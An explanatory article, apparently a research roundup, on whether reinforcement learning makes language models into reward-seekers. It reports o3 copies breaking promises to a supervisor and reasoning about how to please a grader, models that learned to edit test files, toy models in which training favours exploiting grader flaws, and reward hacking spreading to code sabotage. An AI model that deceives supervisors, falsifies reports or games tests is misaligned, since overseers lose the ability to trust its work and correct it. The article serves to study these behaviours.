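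The next experiment was about honesty instead of programming style. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. In the test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then it can finish its programming task only by using that tool. The table shows how often two of the copies broke the promise.

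| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second for the early copy, and about 68 times as high for the late copy. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

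In one attempt, which the researchers picked as a clear example, the late copy recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests, that the tests would fail if the copy stopped honestly, and that it should make the promise and break it.

The late copy was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents behind that figure didn't make it more dishonest. After it learned that the grader rewards honesty, it mostly kept its promise, even though it had also learned that leadership wanted the task finished. Both sets of documents made the early copy break its promise much less often than before. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, whichever party was said to value it.

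Someone reading only the model's written reasoning would have missed most of this difference. The early and late copies both reasoned about the grader in roughly 30% of attempts on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking.

### Models trained to exploit their rewards

If the method measures reward-seeking, it should give high readings for models that have learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two such models. It had trained them with RL on programming problems, rewarding every solution that passed the tests, and both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems.

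Højmark and colleagues measured how these models chose between two ways of building a list in Python. The average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that cheated. The documents about the grader didn't mention editing test files, so this version had probably learned something broader than a single trick.

In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had also noticed that Kimi developed reward-seeking more slowly and reasoned about it less openly. But the documents described OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may be less relevant to a model from another company.

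### What came from text and what came from RL

The early and late copies of o3 formed their beliefs about the grader by predicting text from the same documents, but the disposition to act on those beliefs grew during RL.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also produce a strong pull towards the grader, at least by the same measure. Højmark and colleagues used it to make their grader-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b. They instructed the original model to act on the grader's behalf, kept the attempts in which it did so, removed all mention of the instruction, and trained the model to imitate the result. On short programming tasks, the trained model's gap in favour of the grader over users was 81 points. The researchers warn that so little training may have taught it a surface pattern and not a deep preference.

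Somebody designed those examples to teach reward-seeking, whereas in the o3 run it grew as a side effect of training on other tasks. A yoked control would show whether o3 had to act for this to happen. Researchers could train the early copy to imitate everything that later copies wrote during the run, then measure its gap. Højmark and colleagues did not run this control, so their results can't separate the effect of acting from the effect of the text that RL produced.

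They considered whether later copies were better at absorbing the documents or had more time to recall them while reasoning. Neither explanation fits well, because both would also have widened the gaps between the other parties.

The rise was strong on the short programming tasks and on the promise test, but mixed on ordinary programming exercises with tools and on tasks that included a moral dilemma. Models also recalled the documents less reliably in some settings, so a small gap may mean only that the model had forgotten them.

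The larger uncertainty is whether other RL runs have the same effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji reported in December 2026 that the effect did not appear when they tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have released copies from before and after RL. This result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to refine their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that it could fail to detect reward-seeking in a new model. But the result is also what we would expect if reward-seeking depends on how much RL a model receives and on which tasks.

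### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, uses a simple mathematical model to argue that training in varied environments encourages reward-seeking rather than preventing it. A trick that works in one environment usually fails in the next, but thinking about what the grader rewards is useful in almost every environment, so almost all of them can reinforce it.

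In this model, each attempt is either reward-seeking or guided by habits that suit only the current environment. If $p$ is the chance of a reward-seeking attempt, $s_r$ the success rate of such attempts and $s_h$ the success rate of the habits, the expected reward is

$$J = p\,s_r + (1-p)\,s_h$$

Training can raise $J$ by making reward-seeking more common or by improving the habits. If it adjusts the log-odds of each quantity, the strength of the two pushes is

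$$\text{reward-seeking: } p(1-p)(s_r - s_h) \qquad\qquad \text{habits: } (1-p)\,s_h(1-s_h)$$

Suppose reward-seeking is rare but effective, with $p$ = 1%, $s_r$ = 60% and $s_h$ = 20%. In a single environment, the push on reward-seeking is about 0.004 and the push on the habits is about 0.158, roughly 40 times as strong. The habits soon work as well as reward-seeking, which never becomes common.

Now suppose a model trains in many environments, and that reward-seeking learned in one carries over fully to the others while habits don't carry over at all. Training in every environment then adds to the same reward-seeking, but each set of habits is strengthened only in the environment where it was learned.

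| Number of environments | Total push on reward-seeking | Push on each set of habits | What the model ends up using |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.158 | Habits |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.158 | Habits |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.158 | Reward-seeking |

With 100 environments, reward-seeking takes over when the habits have reached a success rate of only about 30%. The same happens with a fixed training budget, because spreading it over 100 environments leaves the total push on reward-seeking at 0.004 but cuts the push on each set of habits to about 0.0016.

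If reward-seeking started out ten times rarer, it would need about ten times as many environments to become dominant. *Physics of RL* similarly finds in simulations that the number of environments needed rises steadily as the initial chance of reward-seeking falls. A developer therefore can't rule out reward-seeking just because a model almost never shows it before RL.

Whether training favours reward-seeking depends heavily on the assumptions. Like reward-seeking, general skills such as arithmetic and careful checking help in many environments. If a model has good general skills, thinking about the grader may add nothing to its success, and then training won't favour it. Reward-seeking may also not work without skills specific to the environment, since knowing that a grader runs certain tests is of little use to a model that can neither pass nor get around them.

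In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which describes in measurable terms the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. They tested it on several training setups and models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. The o3 experiment doesn't test this prediction, because it followed one run and didn't compare more and less varied training.

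### Characters learned from text

A rival view is that models get their goals mostly from text. To predict what people write, a model has to imitate many kinds of writer, including honest advisers, flatterers and cheats. Later training makes the model more likely to imitate some of these writers than others.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* connects this idea, known as the persona selection model, to RL. It defines "motivations" as high-level features that a model uses to simulate a character. These features describe the writer more than the situation, so they can affect behaviour in many settings. When RL rewards an answer, it may also strengthen the character behind that answer. This account fits the finding that RL on text problems usually changes a pretrained model's internal activity only slightly.

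Geodesic, an AI safety research group, has used a toy model to show how much the starting point could matter. In this model, training adjusts the preference for each strategy $i$ in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where $\pi_i$ is the strategy's current probability, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar{r}$ the average reward. If two strategies earn the same reward, the more common one gets the bigger push, which makes it more common still.

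Suppose a model starts out solving a task 2% of the time because it wants to help the user and 1% of the time because it wants a high score, and failing otherwise. By the time reinforcement learning has raised its success rate to 90%, it acts from the wish to help on about 85% of attempts and from the wish for a high score on about 5%, so the ratio has grown from 2:1 to about 16:1. If the starting figures were swapped, the wish for a high score would dominate instead. The developer would see the same rewards in both cases, and would discover the difference only in a situation where the two motives lead to different actions.

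A good starting point offers less protection when the bad strategy earns a higher reward. Geodesic considers a model that can either do a task properly, for an average reward of 0.8, or exploit a flaw in the grader, for a reward of 1. If the model does the task properly on 20% of attempts, exploits the flaw on 2% and fails on the rest, training pushes it towards proper work nearly eight times as strongly as towards the exploit. But once it does the task properly on 98% of attempts and exploits the flaw on 2%, the average reward is 0.804. The reward for proper work is now slightly below average, so training pushes the model away from it. In this toy example, enough training always leads the model to exploit the flaw.

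Chance also matters, because training estimates each update from a limited number of attempts. If the model happens to find the exploit early in a run, it may settle on it even from a good starting point.

Real models are far more complicated than the toy model, but RL had similar effects in an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, which Geodesic cites. Before RL began, the researchers used SFT to give models a mixture of behaviours, much as the toy model assumes. Højmark and colleagues' results also provide some evidence that text shapes a model's starting point. An early copy of o3 became more honest after they trained it to predict documents about honesty, even when those documents described a grader that rewarded dishonesty.

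RL may also favour some characters over others. *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* argues that rewarding outcomes strengthens whatever reasoning is good at achieving them, so a character that cares only about results has an advantage over one that follows principles. A commenter points out that developers could also score how the model reached a result, for example by checking whether its reasoning followed the principles they had set.

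The two accounts are compatible, since pretraining could supply a character that cares about scores and RL could make it common. But they imply different priorities for developers. If characters matter most, the text a model learns from before RL could largely determine its goals. If differences in reward matter most, starting RL with a good character only delays the problem, and the developer has to remove the flaws from the graders.

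### When cheating spreads

If RL strengthens a character and not just a behaviour, rewarding one kind of bad behaviour should lead to others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in programming environments with flaws it could exploit. The model learned to exploit them and also began to misbehave in situations unlike its training, for example by trying to sabotage code.

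How far the misbehaviour spread depended on how the researchers framed the task. With a method called inoculation prompting, they told the model during training that exploiting the flaws was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the cheating led to much less misbehaviour elsewhere. The reward for cheating was the same with or without this message, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. A natural explanation under the persona account is that someone who cheats with permission is only following instructions, and so is less likely to break other rules than someone who cheats without it.

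Højmark and colleagues offer a related explanation. They think that rewarding a model for an action developers don't want teaches it to treat the grader's approval as a separate target from doing the task properly, and that permission to cheat brings the two targets closer together. They also cite work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showing that models trained with such permission can still generalise badly.

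Good behaviour can spread too. In other experiments, researchers used RL to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk in realistic situations. The trained models did better on most of the 50-plus tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour than a comparison model that had used the same amount of computing.

It is harder to tell whether such training removes reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model that correctly guesses that the grader rewards honesty will behave honestly and get the full reward, so training has nothing to correct. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work from the same groups, in which training against scheming generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.
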